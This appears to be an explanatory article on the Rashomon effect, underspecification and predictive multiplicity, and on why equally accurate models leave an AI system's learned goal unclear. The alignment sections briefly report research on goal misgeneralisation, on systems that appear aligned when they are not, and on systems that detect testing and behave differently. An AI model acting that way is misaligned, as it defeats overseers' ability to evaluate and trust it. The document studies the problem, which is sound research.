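# Equally accurate models and the problem of identifying learned goals

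## Why good performance does not settle what a system learned

In machine learning, the Rashomon effect occurs when many different models fit the same data about equally well. It first troubled statisticians because it undermines explanation. If two equations predict a disease equally well from different measurements, neither reliably identifies the cause. AI alignment researchers, who try to get AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, have a related worry. If many systems would have done equally well in training, and some of them pursue different goals, then a good training result does not show which goal the trained system pursues.

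### Models, loss and data

Here, a model is a rule that turns an input into an output. For example, it might turn a photograph into the word "cow", or half a sentence into a guess at the next word. Most current AI systems are neural networks, whose rules depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A learning method's hypothesis class is the set of all models it could return. For a network of a given design, that means every rule that some setting of the weights would produce.

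Training picks a model from this class by its loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on an example. It repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to lower the average loss on a collection of examples called the training data. Developers then usually test the model on examples they held back. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) likens a good score on this test to a contract about the model's average performance on future data, so long as those data come from the same source as the training examples.

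A model that passes its tests can still fail in situations that differ from those in its training and test data. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a cow detector whose training and test photographs all show cows in grassy fields. The detector may rely on the grass, pass its tests, and then miss a cow standing on sand. Such a difference between the situations met in training and those met later is called a distribution shift.

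Sometimes the wrong rule scores best on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-lesion classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks carried real information about the diagnosis, so the best-scoring model had to use them. But the researchers found that models also fail when a sensible rule would have scored as well as any other, because nothing in training favours the sensible rule over others with the same score. They call this underspecification, meaning that training and its tests don't determine how the model behaves on inputs unlike the training data.

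### A toy example

Suppose a machine looks at objects and takes some of them. It registers whether each object is red, whether it is round, and whether it is on the left. These three yes-or-no features give 2^3 = 8 possible inputs. A rule assigns "take" or "leave" to each of the eight, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules, and the hypothesis class contains them all.

In training, the red objects happen to be exactly the round ones, and the right answer is to take these and leave the rest. The machine therefore receives only four of the eight possible combinations of color, shape and position. It gets red round objects and objects that are neither red nor round, each on the left and on the right. Training determines the answers for those four inputs, but each of the other four could be taken or left, so 2^4 = 16 rules fit the training data perfectly.

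Four of the 16 ignore position:

| Rule | Red and round (seen) | Neither (seen) | Red, not round (unseen) | Round, not red (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take red things | take | leave | take | leave |
| Take round things | take | leave | leave | take |
| Take things that are both | take | leave | leave | leave |
| Take things that are either | take | leave | take | take |

The remaining 12 are odder, such as "take red things on the left and round things on the right". They fit just as well.

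More data of the same kind does not narrow down the 16 rules. After another million objects, each either both red and round or neither, all 16 are still equally accurate. Statisticians call the rule "not identifiable" because even an unlimited supply of such data does not determine it uniquely. But showing the machine one object of a new kind, a red cube on the left, along with the right answer, eliminates eight of the 16 rules, including either "take red things" or "take round things", depending on the answer.

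A vote among the 16 remaining rules would tie on every unseen input. Before the red cube appears, for example, the system would take it under eight of the rules and leave it under the other eight. More generally, Riddle (1999) states in lecture notes that a learner with no prior assumptions has no rational basis for classifying unseen cases. Any learner that does generalise has an inductive bias. Gordon and desJardins, quoting a 1980 definition, describe this as any basis for preferring one generalisation to another beyond consistency with the examples.

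A bias can come from a smaller hypothesis class. If the machine could represent only rules that require, forbid or ignore each feature (such as "red and not on the left"), there would be 27 rules, and three would fit the data ("red", "round", and "red and round"). A bias can also come from a training procedure that reaches some rules in a large class more readily than others. In both cases, any preference between red and round comes from something other than the data. Experimenters have tested similar cases. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that was trained to reach yellow lines in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem.

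### Breiman's essay and Kurosawa's film

The name comes from the statistician Leo Breiman, who borrowed it from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four people give conflicting accounts of a samurai's death. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, wrote that the witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories. This describes statistics better than the film, where the witnesses disagree even about the weapon. Other fields also use the name for similar puzzles. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) adopts a definition in which several accounts are equally plausible and no evidence favors one over the others, and this lack of evidence is the part that carries over to machine learning.

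Breiman defined the Rashomon effect as "a multitude of different descriptions" within a class of functions, all with about the same minimum error rate. In his simplest example, an analyst uses a linear equation to predict an outcome from five of 30 measured variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and he wrote that many of the resulting equations will generally come within 1% of the lowest error. He printed three illustrative equations, and no variable appeared in all three. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, changing only its random starting weights, and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

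He was criticizing a habit among his fellow statisticians. Two of them could each fit a model to the same data, run the standard checks, and become convinced of incompatible accounts of how nature works.

Models of modern data can also reach similar accuracy while relying on different variables. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used seven kinds of model to predict loan defaults from a set of credit histories. Test accuracy ranged from about 70% to 74%. To see what some of the better models relied on, they scrambled one variable at a time and measured how much the loss rose. Scrambling a measure of revolving debt raised the loss of a logistic regression (a standard linear method) by 23% but made no difference to the most accurate of the seven models.

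### From rules to goals

The word "goal" applies more naturally to systems that act over many steps than to these models, none of which has a goal in any interesting sense. In reinforcement learning, an agent in some state takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state. The reward function assigns the reward at each step, and training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. The agent's policy is the rule that gives its action, or the probability of each possible action, in each state. In the earlier vocabulary, policies are the members of the hypothesis class, and low reward corresponds to high loss. This framework also applies to language models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers first train them on huge collections of text and other data, then refine them by methods that include reinforcement learning, with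 rewards based on human feedback or on whether answers are correct, as in mathematics.

Suppose a robot in a room with the toy objects gets one point for each red thing it carries to a bin. As long as every red thing is round and every round thing is red, a reward function for round things would give the same points at every step, so a robot that seeks red things and a robot that seeks round things both get full marks. In a room of red cubes and green balls, both robots will still plan their routes and steer around the furniture, but the first will fill the bin with cubes and the second with balls.

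If the developer wanted red things and got the second robot, this is goal misgeneralisation. The robot competently pursues, in a new situation, a goal that fitted the training reward but was not the intended one. The reward function had no mistake in it. In *Risks from Learned Optimization*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues attributed the difficulty to the fact that developers choose the objective used for training but cannot directly specify the objective that a trained system may come to have.

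### How many, how different, and different in what

It helps to ask separately how many models fit the data, how those models differ, and whether they differ in their goals.

We can infer little about learned goals from the number of equally accurate models. The toy machine has 16 perfect rules, but few people would call "red on the left, round on the right" a goal. In a neural network, many settings of the weights can produce the same rule, so a vast number of good models might all have the same goal.

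Models can also behave identically while differing internally. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained several policies to imitate the same expert and used formal verification to find those that behaved identically throughout the task. Some of these policies gave different weight to the features of their input, and the researchers report that such differences had practical consequences once the environment changed. Even then, a policy that relies on the wrong feature may simply make mistakes in the new environment, which is different from pursuing another goal.

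Whether two models differ in their goals depends on what "goal" means, and researchers use the word in at least two senses. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) counts a goal as consistent with a model's behaviour if the behaviour amounts to doing that task well, and makes no claim about what is inside the model. A system can have several of these as-if goals at once. For example, "fetch red things" and "fetch round things" both describe either robot's behaviour in training. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) concerns something stronger, a policy that chooses what to do by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured outcome. A representation of that outcome is an internal objective if it causally guides the choice of actions.

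Some researchers doubt that networks contain learned goals to find. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes an experiment with up to 1,000 small linear networks, each trained on one of two tasks. A second classifier could not learn to identify a network's training task from its raw weights alone. The paper concludes that networks do not encode goals directly. Linear classifiers do no planning, so they provide limited evidence for that conclusion, but the experiment does show that a difference in training task can be hard to detect in the weights.

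### The argument

With these distinctions in place, the worry about learned goals becomes an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Many models fit the training data about equally well.
2. These models differ inside.
3. Some of the differences are differences of goal.
4. Behaviour in training cannot tell the models with different goals apart.
5. So the goal that the system learned is unknown.

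Ngo and colleagues defend the related but stronger claim that highly capable systems trained by today's methods could well learn goals that conflict with human interests, and could appear aligned when they are not.

The first premise has the most evidence behind it, though researchers disagree about where it holds. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, ties the effect to noise, where outcomes depend partly on chance given the inputs, as with loan defaults. She says it may be weaker where the answer is fixed, such as whether a photograph contains a chair. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, thinks the effect is stronger in neural networks, including image classifiers, because their hypothesis classes are so large. The toy example suggests how both could be right. It has no noise, yet 16 rules still fit because half of the inputs never appeared in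 the data. Both noise and gaps in the data produce equally good models, but the gaps matter most for behaviour in new situations.

Premise 4 is easy to overstate, because systems with equal scores can still behave differently. If one object in a thousand had been a red cube, the two robots would have earned nearly the same total, but a recording of the right moment would have shown the difference between them. Where their behaviour is the same throughout, the premise holds trivially. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) extends it from training to testing. A finite set of behavioural tests narrows the possibilities to a class of hypotheses, including the true one, that would all have produced the same results. The problem is worse if a system can detect signs that it is being tested and act accordingly. Santos-Grueiro does not conclude that testing is useless, since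 tests still expose failures and put bounds on behaviour in the conditions they cover.

The conclusion that the learned goal is "unknown" could mean only that the goal is not certain, or that nobody has grounds for a better guess than chance. The premises support the weaker reading. The stronger one also requires that nothing besides behaviour in training bears on the matter, which is far from obvious. Suppose the toy machine has a camera that registers colour sharply and shape poorly. The training data would still fit all 16 rules, but anyone who knew about the camera would guess that the rule is about red.

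## The set of nearly best models and how large it is

To count the models that fit "about equally well", someone first has to decide how much worse than the best a model may be. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, write this tolerance as θ. The Rashomon set is then every model f in the hypothesis class that satisfies

L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ,

where L is the loss on the training data. If the best model gets 20% of the cases wrong and θ is 5 percentage points, the set includes every model that gets at most 25% wrong. Researchers who study decision trees usually make the tolerance a proportion of the best loss instead. A tolerance of 5% would then admit only models with error rates up to 21%.

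The same definition works for agents, with reward in place of loss. The set then contains the near-optimal policies, those whose expected training reward is within a stated tolerance of the maximum. If one red thing in a thousand is a cube and the rest are balls, a robot that fetches only balls earns 99.9% of the maximum reward for fetching red things. Its policy is in the set at a tolerance of 1% but not at 0.01%.

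A model can also qualify on the training data by luck. Semenova and colleagues bound that risk for a model chosen before anyone looks at the data. Suppose there are n independent examples and the loss lies between 0 and 1. If the model's average training loss is at or below some threshold, its average loss on future cases from the same source will exceed that threshold by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − e^(−2nε²). For 1,000 examples and ε = 0.05, this probability is at least 99.3%. The bound does not cover a distribution shift, such as the first appearance of a red cube.

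### Count, volume and ratio

When the hypothesis class is finite, the size of the set is the number of models in it, such as the toy machine's 16 perfect rules. When models have continuous weights, there are usually infinitely many good ones, so size is measured by the Rashomon volume, which is how much of the space of models the set fills. An analyst can count some regions of that space more heavily than others. The Rashomon ratio divides the count or volume of the set by that of the whole class.

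The count and the ratio can move in opposite directions, so a tiny ratio can still leave an enormous number of alternatives. Fifty good models in a class of 1,000 make a ratio of 5%. If the analyst enlarges the class to 1,000,000 models and 5,000 of them are good, the count rises a hundredfold but the ratio falls to 0.5%. Restricting the toy machine to 27 simple rules had the opposite effect, reducing the number that fitted from 16 to three but raising the ratio from about 6% to 11%.

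Both measures count two models separately even if they make the same predictions. Semenova and colleagues also define a pattern ratio, which counts models with the same predictions on the data set only once. It is the number of distinct prediction patterns in the Rashomon set divided by the number that the whole class can produce. The 27 simple rules produce ten patterns on the four training inputs, and the three good rules all produce the same one, so the pattern ratio is one in ten. This grouping is too coarse for questions about goals, because it counts "take red things" and "take round things" as one model, although these are the two rules that the developer most wants to tell apart.

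The pattern ratio helps explain why good models are rare in flexible classes. If a class can produce every pattern of yes-or-no answers on n examples, the ratio is the number of patterns with at most θn errors divided by 2^n, where θ is the tolerance. With 100 examples and a tolerance of 5 percentage points, about 79 million of the 2^100 possible patterns have five errors or fewer, so the ratio is about 6 × 10^-23. It is this small because most patterns are right on about half the examples.

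### Formulas and samples

For linear regression, the size of the Rashomon set has an exact formula. The loss is the sum of squared errors, and ridge regression, a common variant, adds a penalty of C times the sum of the squared weights. Semenova and colleagues show that the good models form an ellipsoid around the best one. Its volume is θ^(p/2), times a constant that depends only on the number of weights p, divided by the product of √(σᵢ² + C) over all i. Each σᵢ measures how much the inputs vary in one direction. With two weights and no penalty, the set is an ellipse of area πθ/(σ₁σ₂), so when the inputs hardly vary in some direction, many different weights fit nearly as well as the best ones.

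*Why are there many equally good models?* (Parikh, 2026) gives the example of two inputs with a correlation of about 0.99. If both are on the same scale, the formula makes the ellipse about 14 times as long as it is wide, with about seven times the area it would have if the inputs were uncorrelated. Moving along the ellipse's length raises one weight and lowers the other but barely changes the predictions. An analyst could report that either input accounts for nearly all of the prediction.

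The formula does not include the outcomes. For a fixed θ, two data sets with the same inputs have Rashomon sets of the same volume, even if the outcomes in one are almost pure noise. Semenova and colleagues note that for other methods, the volume generally depends on the outcomes too.

Most other classes have no such formula, so researchers have to sample. The simplest method is to draw models at random and see what share qualify. A standard bound implies that about 18,000 draws will estimate the ratio to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. But that margin is too wide to be useful if the ratio is far below one percentage point, and few or no draws will qualify. Importance sampling avoids this problem by drawing mostly from the region where good models are likely, then weighting each draw to correct for the bias.

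Semenova and colleagues used importance sampling on decision trees. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions. Each branch ends in a leaf, which holds a prediction, and the tree's depth is the largest number of questions on any branch. For each of 38 classification data sets, the researchers repeatedly drew 250,000 trees of depth seven, with leaf predictions chosen to fit the training data. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the ratios they call large were around 10^-37 % or 10^-38 %, and the small ones were 10^-40 % or less.

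These ratios are small partly because a tree's leaves can be filled in so many ways. A full tree of depth seven has 2^7 = 128 leaves, which can be filled with yes or no in 2^128 ways, or about 3 × 10^38. If only one of those ways works for each arrangement of questions, the ratio cannot exceed about 3 × 10^-37 %, even on a data set where every arrangement works. The "large" ratios are close to that ceiling. Semenova and colleagues warn that a class with too many irrelevant models can make the ratio look artificially small.

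They also looked for an easier way to detect a large ratio. On the data sets with the largest ratios, five standard learning methods reached training accuracies within about 5% of one another. But the methods also agreed on some data sets with small ratios, so agreement is only weak evidence of a large ratio.

### Listing every good tree

In *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022) listed the whole set of nearly best sparse trees, which have few leaves. Their program, TreeFARMS, scores a tree by its error rate plus a penalty λ for each leaf. With λ = 0.01, an extra leaf worsens the score unless it corrects at least 1% of the cases.

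There are too many possible trees to check each one. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of about 8.4 × 10^18 trees of depth four for only 20 yes-or-no features. TreeFARMS instead builds trees piece by piece. It discards a partial tree, and everything that could grow from it, when the finished leaves already contain too many errors for the tree to qualify even if the rest were perfect. It can also add to this count the errors that no tree could avoid, as when two people have identical features but different outcomes.

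The table gives approximate counts of the trees whose score is within 10% of the best, with λ = 0.01. Each count is the program's running time multiplied by the number of qualifying trees it found per second.

| Data set | Rows | Yes-or-no features | Trees in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monk2 (a standard test problem) | 169 | 11 | 106 million |
| Expensive Restaurant (would a driver accept a coupon?) | 1,417 | 15 | 440 million |
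| Coffee House (same survey) | 3,816 | 15 | 12 million |
| Bar (same survey) | 1,913 | 15 | 5.1 million |
| Bar-7 (the Bar data with other features) | 1,913 | 14 | 150,000 |
| COMPAS (will a released defendant be arrested again within two years?) | 6,907 | 12 | 270,000 |
| FICO (will a borrower default?) | 10,459 | 17 | 81,000 |

The two Bar rows come from the same survey answers, but their counts differ more than thirtyfold because they use different features. The settings have an even larger effect. When Xin and colleagues halved the leaf penalty for COMPAS and raised the tolerance to 15%, the set grew nearly four-million-fold, to about 10^12 trees. A data set therefore has no single Rashomon set, and a count means little unless the tolerance and hypothesis class are also stated.

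The counts also include some repetition, because different trees can express the same rule. For example, a tree for the rule "take things that are both red and round" can test either colour or shape first.

Xin and colleagues compared their list with the results of more ordinary methods, such as training many trees on random parts of the data. In the 46 seconds that TreeFARMS needed for Monk2, a method that samples trees at random according to their fit found 488 distinct trees. The other methods found about 20,000 each, and most of the trees from all these methods did not qualify as nearly best. Retraining a model a few times may therefore reveal only a small fraction of the good models.

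Later programs handle larger problems. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that lists the trees from best to worst, so a user can stop it at any point and keep the best ones found so far. It is up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS. A short list may be enough for some purposes. On 26 of 29 data sets, the best 100 trees gave much the same five most important variables as the best 10,000 did, although the full ranking of variables was less stable. The program still needs yes-or-no features, and Arslan and colleagues acknowledge that full lists become impractical for deeper trees and larger data sets.

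Heile and colleagues give up the guarantee of a complete list. After each possible question, their program PRAXIS quickly estimates how good the finished tree could be, and it drops the questions with poor estimates. Every tree it returns meets the threshold, but it can miss others. Where the researchers could compare its output with a complete list, it had found more than 98% of the trees on average. It took 35 seconds on a table with 472 features, while the program by Arslan and colleagues took more than 34 hours. It also finished a table with 11 million rows in 40 minutes, and no competing program finished that table within the limits of 90 hours and 200 gigabytes of memory.

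### How the ratio changes as the class grows

Semenova and colleagues also tracked the Rashomon ratio as they enlarged the hypothesis class from trees of depth one to trees of depth seven, using the same 38 classification data sets from a public collection at the University of California, Irvine (UCI). At first, deeper trees reduce the lowest achievable error while the ratio changes little. Then the error levels off and the ratio falls sharply. With error on the horizontal axis and the logarithm of the ratio on the vertical axis, the points move left along the top and then down, forming the Greek letter Γ.

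They report the same shape for 14 regression data sets, where they used polynomials of degree one to eight and plotted volume instead of the ratio. All 52 data sets therefore show the shape, although some of the curves are partial. On easy problems, such as telling handwritten zeros from ones, a very shallow tree does about as well as a deep one, and only the downward part of the curve appears. The researchers suggest using the corner of the curve to choose how complex a class of models to search.

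Part of the shape for trees follows from how they are counted. Each extra level doubles the number of leaves in a full tree and so squares the number of ways to fill them, from 256 at depth three to about 3 × 10^38 at depth seven. The number of good trees also grows, but more slowly, so the ratio falls by many orders of magnitude. The number grows because, once the error has levelled off, good shallow trees still qualify in the deeper class, which adds good trees of its own.

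Nearly all of this evidence concerns small tables of data. The tables Xin and colleagues prepared have 151 to 10,459 rows and 10 to 32 features. Most of the classification data sets Semenova and colleagues used have 15 to 25 features, and the researchers caution that trees of depth seven may be a poor stand-in for other models on data such as images. PRAXIS extends the counts to millions of rows, but only for shallow trees. None of these counts covers neural networks, including language models.

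### Which causes survive unlimited data

Whether more data would shrink a Rashomon set depends on why the set is large. Parikh divides the causes into three groups:

| Cause | Examples | Effect of unlimited data of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Too few examples; noisy outcomes | Removes it |
| Structural | A loss with several separate minima; relevant variables that nobody recorded | Leaves it in place |
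| Procedural | Training that stops early or depends on its random start; a class that excludes the true model | Not enough to remove it; better methods or a broader class might |

With few examples, a model that is truly worse can match the best one by chance, and noise makes this more likely. Parikh also describes how noise leads analysts to use simpler model classes, because complex models tend to fit the noise. These simpler classes tend to have larger Rashomon ratios.

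A structural cause is easiest to see in causal models. Suppose X and Z are correlated, but not among cases with the same value of Y. X might influence Y, which in turn influences Z, or Y might influence both X and Z. Both accounts fit any amount of passively collected data, but they predict different results if someone intervenes to change X, so an experiment could distinguish them.

Restrictions on the model class, one of the procedural causes, can make the set of nearly best models smaller or larger. They made it smaller for the toy machine. But if a restriction rules out the true model, many imperfect substitutes may be roughly tied for best.

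More data removes doubt about which model is best, but a fixed tolerance still admits models that really are slightly worse. The robot that fetches only balls earns 99.9% of the maximum reward, so it stays within a 1% tolerance however long training lasts. Parikh's claim that statistical multiplicity vanishes with infinite data therefore needs a qualification.

Gaps in the data, like those in the toy example, also remain even with unlimited data of the same kind. Parikh discusses them alongside losses with several minima, citing the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues found. But gaps can leave a rule undetermined even when the loss has no separate minima, much as unrecorded variables do.

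### Neural networks

Counting the good weight settings of a neural network greatly overstates the number of different models. A network passes its input through layers of simple units called neurons. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not the function the network computes. A layer of ten neurons has 10! = 3,628,800 possible orderings, and a layer of 100 has about 10^158.

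Many networks also allow rescaling. A common type of neuron, the ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling all the weights that lead into such a neuron and halving those that lead out of it leaves the function unchanged, and the same is true for any other positive factor and its inverse. Each function therefore has infinitely many weight settings. These copies do not differ internally in ways that could matter for goals, since the same neurons compute the same things in a different order or at a different scale.

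For the same reason, the volume of good weight settings is a treacherous measure of how many good functions there are. Rewriting the same functions with different weights can inflate or shrink it, which is why Semenova and colleagues recommend measuring Rashomon sets over functions or prediction patterns. (Whether training tends to find functions that fill more of the weight space is a separate question.)

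Other good weight settings compute different functions. D'Amour and colleagues, for example, studied networks that scored alike on ordinary tests but behaved differently after a distribution shift. Parikh cites two 2018 studies, by Garipov and colleagues and by Draxler and colleagues, which found that paths of nearly constant loss often connect separate minima. With a suitable tolerance, the Rashomon set includes every network along such a path.

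A path of this kind does not show that the networks at its two ends do the same thing. Suppose a version of the toy machine gives each object the score

w × red + (1 − w) × round,

where each feature counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent, and takes the object if the score is above one half. In training, every object that is both red and round scores 1 and every object that is neither scores 0, whatever the value of w. Sliding w from 1 to 0 therefore keeps the loss at its minimum throughout, while "take red things" turns into "take round things". Gradually rescaling a ReLU neuron also produces a perfectly flat path, but along that one the function never changes. The loss alone does not distinguish the two cases.

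Sampling the Rashomon set of a deep network in a way that captures real differences is hard, and Parikh lists efficient methods for it among the open problems. He writes that retraining from new random weights produces different numbers but often similar reasoning. He describes a 2025 attempt to do better, in which Feng and colleagues trained groups of image classifiers to be accurate while relying on different concepts that people can understand. One network might recognise a tiger by its orange colour and stripes, another by signs that it is a hunter, and another by the jungle around it. The networks were similar in their early layers and diverged in the deeper ones. The experiment is evidence that such alternatives exist, but because the training deliberately pushed the networks apart, it does not show how often ordinary training would produce them.

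## How much equally accurate models disagree

A large Rashomon set does not always make a practical difference. If all 270,000 nearly best trees for the COMPAS data gave every defendant the same prediction, it would not matter to any defendant which tree a court used. Predictive multiplicity exists when nearly equally accurate models give conflicting predictions for the same cases. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) proposes two measures of it.

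Both measures compare a baseline model, usually the most accurate one, with every rival whose error rate is within the tolerance. Ambiguity is the share of cases for which at least one rival contradicts the baseline. Discrepancy is the largest share of cases on which any single rival contradicts it. If h₀ is the baseline, h ranges over the rivals, and a bracket counts as 1 when the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise, then for n cases

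ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ maxₕ [h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

discrepancy = maxₕ (1/n) Σᵢ [h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)].

The conflicts counted in ambiguity can come from different rival models, but those counted in discrepancy must all come from one, so discrepancy never exceeds ambiguity.

An example from Marx and colleagues can be restated using the toy objects. Suppose there are 25 red round objects, 25 that are only red, 25 that are only round and 25 that are neither, and the right answer is to take whatever is red or round but not both. A linear classifier adds up points for each feature and selects an object if the total passes a threshold. No linear classifier gets all four groups right, but four get three groups right, each misclassifying a different group. Any two of these four disagree on 50 objects, so discrepancy is 50%, and every object gets conflicting answers, so ambiguity is 100%.

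### Searching for the rivals

Ordinary training is poorly suited to finding the equally accurate model that disagrees most with a given model, because the number of conflicting predictions jumps by whole numbers as the weights change. Marx and colleagues instead used integer programming, a method for optimisation problems in which some unknowns must be whole numbers.

To compute discrepancy for linear classifiers, they let the solver choose the rival's weights and, for each case, an indicator aᵢ that is 1 if the rival agrees with the baseline and 0 if it does not. The solver minimises the sum of the indicators while keeping the rival's error rate within the tolerance. A constraint for each case ties the indicator to the weights:

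M × aᵢ ≥ γ + h₀(xᵢ) × s(xᵢ).

Here h₀(xᵢ) is the baseline's answer, written as +1 or −1, s(xᵢ) is the rival's score, γ is a tiny positive number and M is a large one. If the two models agree, the right-hand side is positive and aᵢ must be 1. If they disagree by a margin of at least γ, aᵢ can be 0.

The solver splits the problem into branches, such as "a₁ is 0" and "a₁ is 1", and discards a branch once it can show that no solution in that branch beats the best one found so far. It returns the exact answer if it finishes, and upper and lower bounds on that answer if it runs out of time.

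Measuring ambiguity requires solving a separate optimization program for each case. The solver looks for the most accurate linear classifier that contradicts the baseline on that case, and the case counts as ambiguous if this classifier's error rate is within the tolerance. These computations are slow, but Ali, Lahoti and Gummadi developed approximations that run up to 10,000 times faster and also work for some non-linear classifiers (*Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination*, 2021).

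On the COMPAS data, the best linear classifier that Marx and colleagues found got 32.7% of the training cases wrong. A single rival with an error rate at most one percentage point higher changed about 17% of the predictions, and 44% could be changed by at least one such rival. On held-out cases, the single rival had an error rate of 34.5%, against 33.4% for the original classifier, and reversed 15.1% of the predictions. Across eight data sets about defendants and released prisoners, ambiguity (the share of predictions that at least one such rival could change) ranged from 4% to 53%.

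The researchers also tried a simpler search, fitting 1,100 logistic regressions with different penalties on the weights. It found a discrepancy of only 7% and an ambiguity of 10% on COMPAS, so it missed most of the disagreement.

### When models give probabilities

Many classifiers give a probability, and turning it into a yes or no can exaggerate or hide disagreement between models. Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, point out that probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 lead to opposite answers although the models barely differ. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, describe two models with nearly equal loss that both answer "no" for the same person, although one puts the risk at 9.3% and the other at 40%.

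Hsu and Calmon's measure, Rashomon capacity, is computed for one case at a time from the probabilities that all the good models assign to the possible answers. For any set of weights on the models, there is a compromise distribution q with the smallest weighted average distance from the models' distributions. Distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence in bits, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. C is the largest value that this smallest average can take across all possible weights, and the Rashomon capacity is 2^C.

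The capacity is 1 if all the good models give identical probabilities. With c possible answers, it can reach c if each answer is given a probability of 1 by some good model. If the only good models gave probabilities of 49% and 51%, the capacity would be about 1.0002. For 9.3% and 40%, it would be about 1.07, which looks small for a gap that could decide whether a patient gets treatment. Hsu and Calmon acknowledge that the capacity can seem low even when the scores vary a lot.

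They also prove that, for any one case, at most c models are enough to give the same capacity as the whole Rashomon set. For a yes-or-no question, these are the models with the lowest and highest probabilities of "yes". So they searched for these extremes directly instead of sampling networks at random. They took a trained network and adjusted its weights to raise the probability of each answer in turn until the loss reached the limit. This revealed more disagreement than training 100 networks from different starting points, but it still gives only a lower bound on the capacity, because the search may miss the most extreme models.

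### What accuracy rules out

The error rates of two yes-or-no classifiers limit how often they can disagree. Wherever they give different answers, exactly one of them is wrong. Every disagreement therefore accounts for one error by one of the models, and

share of disagreements ≤ error rate of the first + error rate of the second.

Two models that are each wrong on 5% of cases differ on at most 10%. The exact share of cases on which they differ is the sum of their error rates minus twice the share that both get wrong, so they reach 10% only if they are never wrong on the same case. The four linear rules for the toy objects reach the limit, with 25% + 25% = 50%. The two COMPAS models are far below it. Their training error rates add up to about 66%, but they disagree on only 17% of cases, so they must share errors on about a quarter of the defendants.

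The limit also holds when there are more than two possible answers, because whenever two models disagree, at least one must be wrong. But it applies only to pairs of models. If 20 models were each wrong on a different 5% of cases, then for every case at least one model would disagree with the baseline. The limit is also an average over all cases, so two models with 5% error could disagree about every member of a group that makes up a tenth of the population.

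Actual disagreement can grow even as the limit on it shrinks. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) cites a theoretical argument that this can happen when the extra accuracy comes from a more complex model, because complex models vary more from one training run to the next.

The most important restriction for questions about learned goals is that the limit holds only on the distribution used to measure the errors. The rules "take red things" and "take round things" make no errors in training, so they cannot disagree there. In a room of red cubes and green balls, they disagree about every object. The inequality remains true in that room, but the two error rates now add up to 100%, and no one could have learned this from the training results.

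D'Amour and colleagues found less extreme disagreement among 50 image classifiers of the same design, ResNet-50. Each classified about 75.9% of pictures correctly on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. With those error rates, any two could have disagreed on up to 48% of the pictures, but on average they disagreed on 16%. On ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings, average accuracy fell to 25.9% and disagreement rose to 51%.

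Part of that rise occurred because models that are both wrong can choose different wrong labels, and because the kinds of object in ObjectNet were harder to begin with. On ImageNet pictures of those same kinds of object, disagreement was already about 25%. It still doubled when the setting changed, although the models' accuracy on ObjectNet varied by only a fraction of a percentage point.

### Underspecification

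Predictive multiplicity and underspecification are easy to confuse. Predictive multiplicity is conflict about the kind of case on which the models have proved equally accurate. Underspecification concerns inputs unlike the training data. The toy machine's 16 perfect rules are a case of underspecification without predictive multiplicity, because they conflict only on unseen inputs. The COMPAS models, by contrast, conflict about ordinary defendants, with no distribution shift at all. (Usage varies. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, list underspecification among the causes of multiplicity.)

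They also differ in which models count. An integer program will find an equally accurate model that no normal training run would produce. Underspecification is a fault in a particular training procedure, so it depends on the models that procedure could return.

D'Amour and colleagues use a textbook model of an epidemic to show how equally accurate models can disagree. In the model, β is the rate of transmission and D is how long people stay infectious. Cases initially grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, so only that difference can be estimated from early data. The growth rate is 0.1 per day if β = 0.3 per day and D = 5 days, and also if β = 0.15 per day and D = 20 days. But about 6% of the population is infected at the peak in the first epidemic, compared with about 30% in the second. When the researchers fitted such a model by gradually reducing its error, the forecast depended on their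 starting value of D.

### The first experiments with language models

Researchers often repeat a training procedure with different random seeds to see what the procedure does not determine. A seed is a number that fixes the arbitrary choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples.

The best-known early experiment used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned (further trained) it 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 runs started from the same BERT weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer. On ordinary test sentences, every model scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and on average two models gave the same answer 93.1% of the time.

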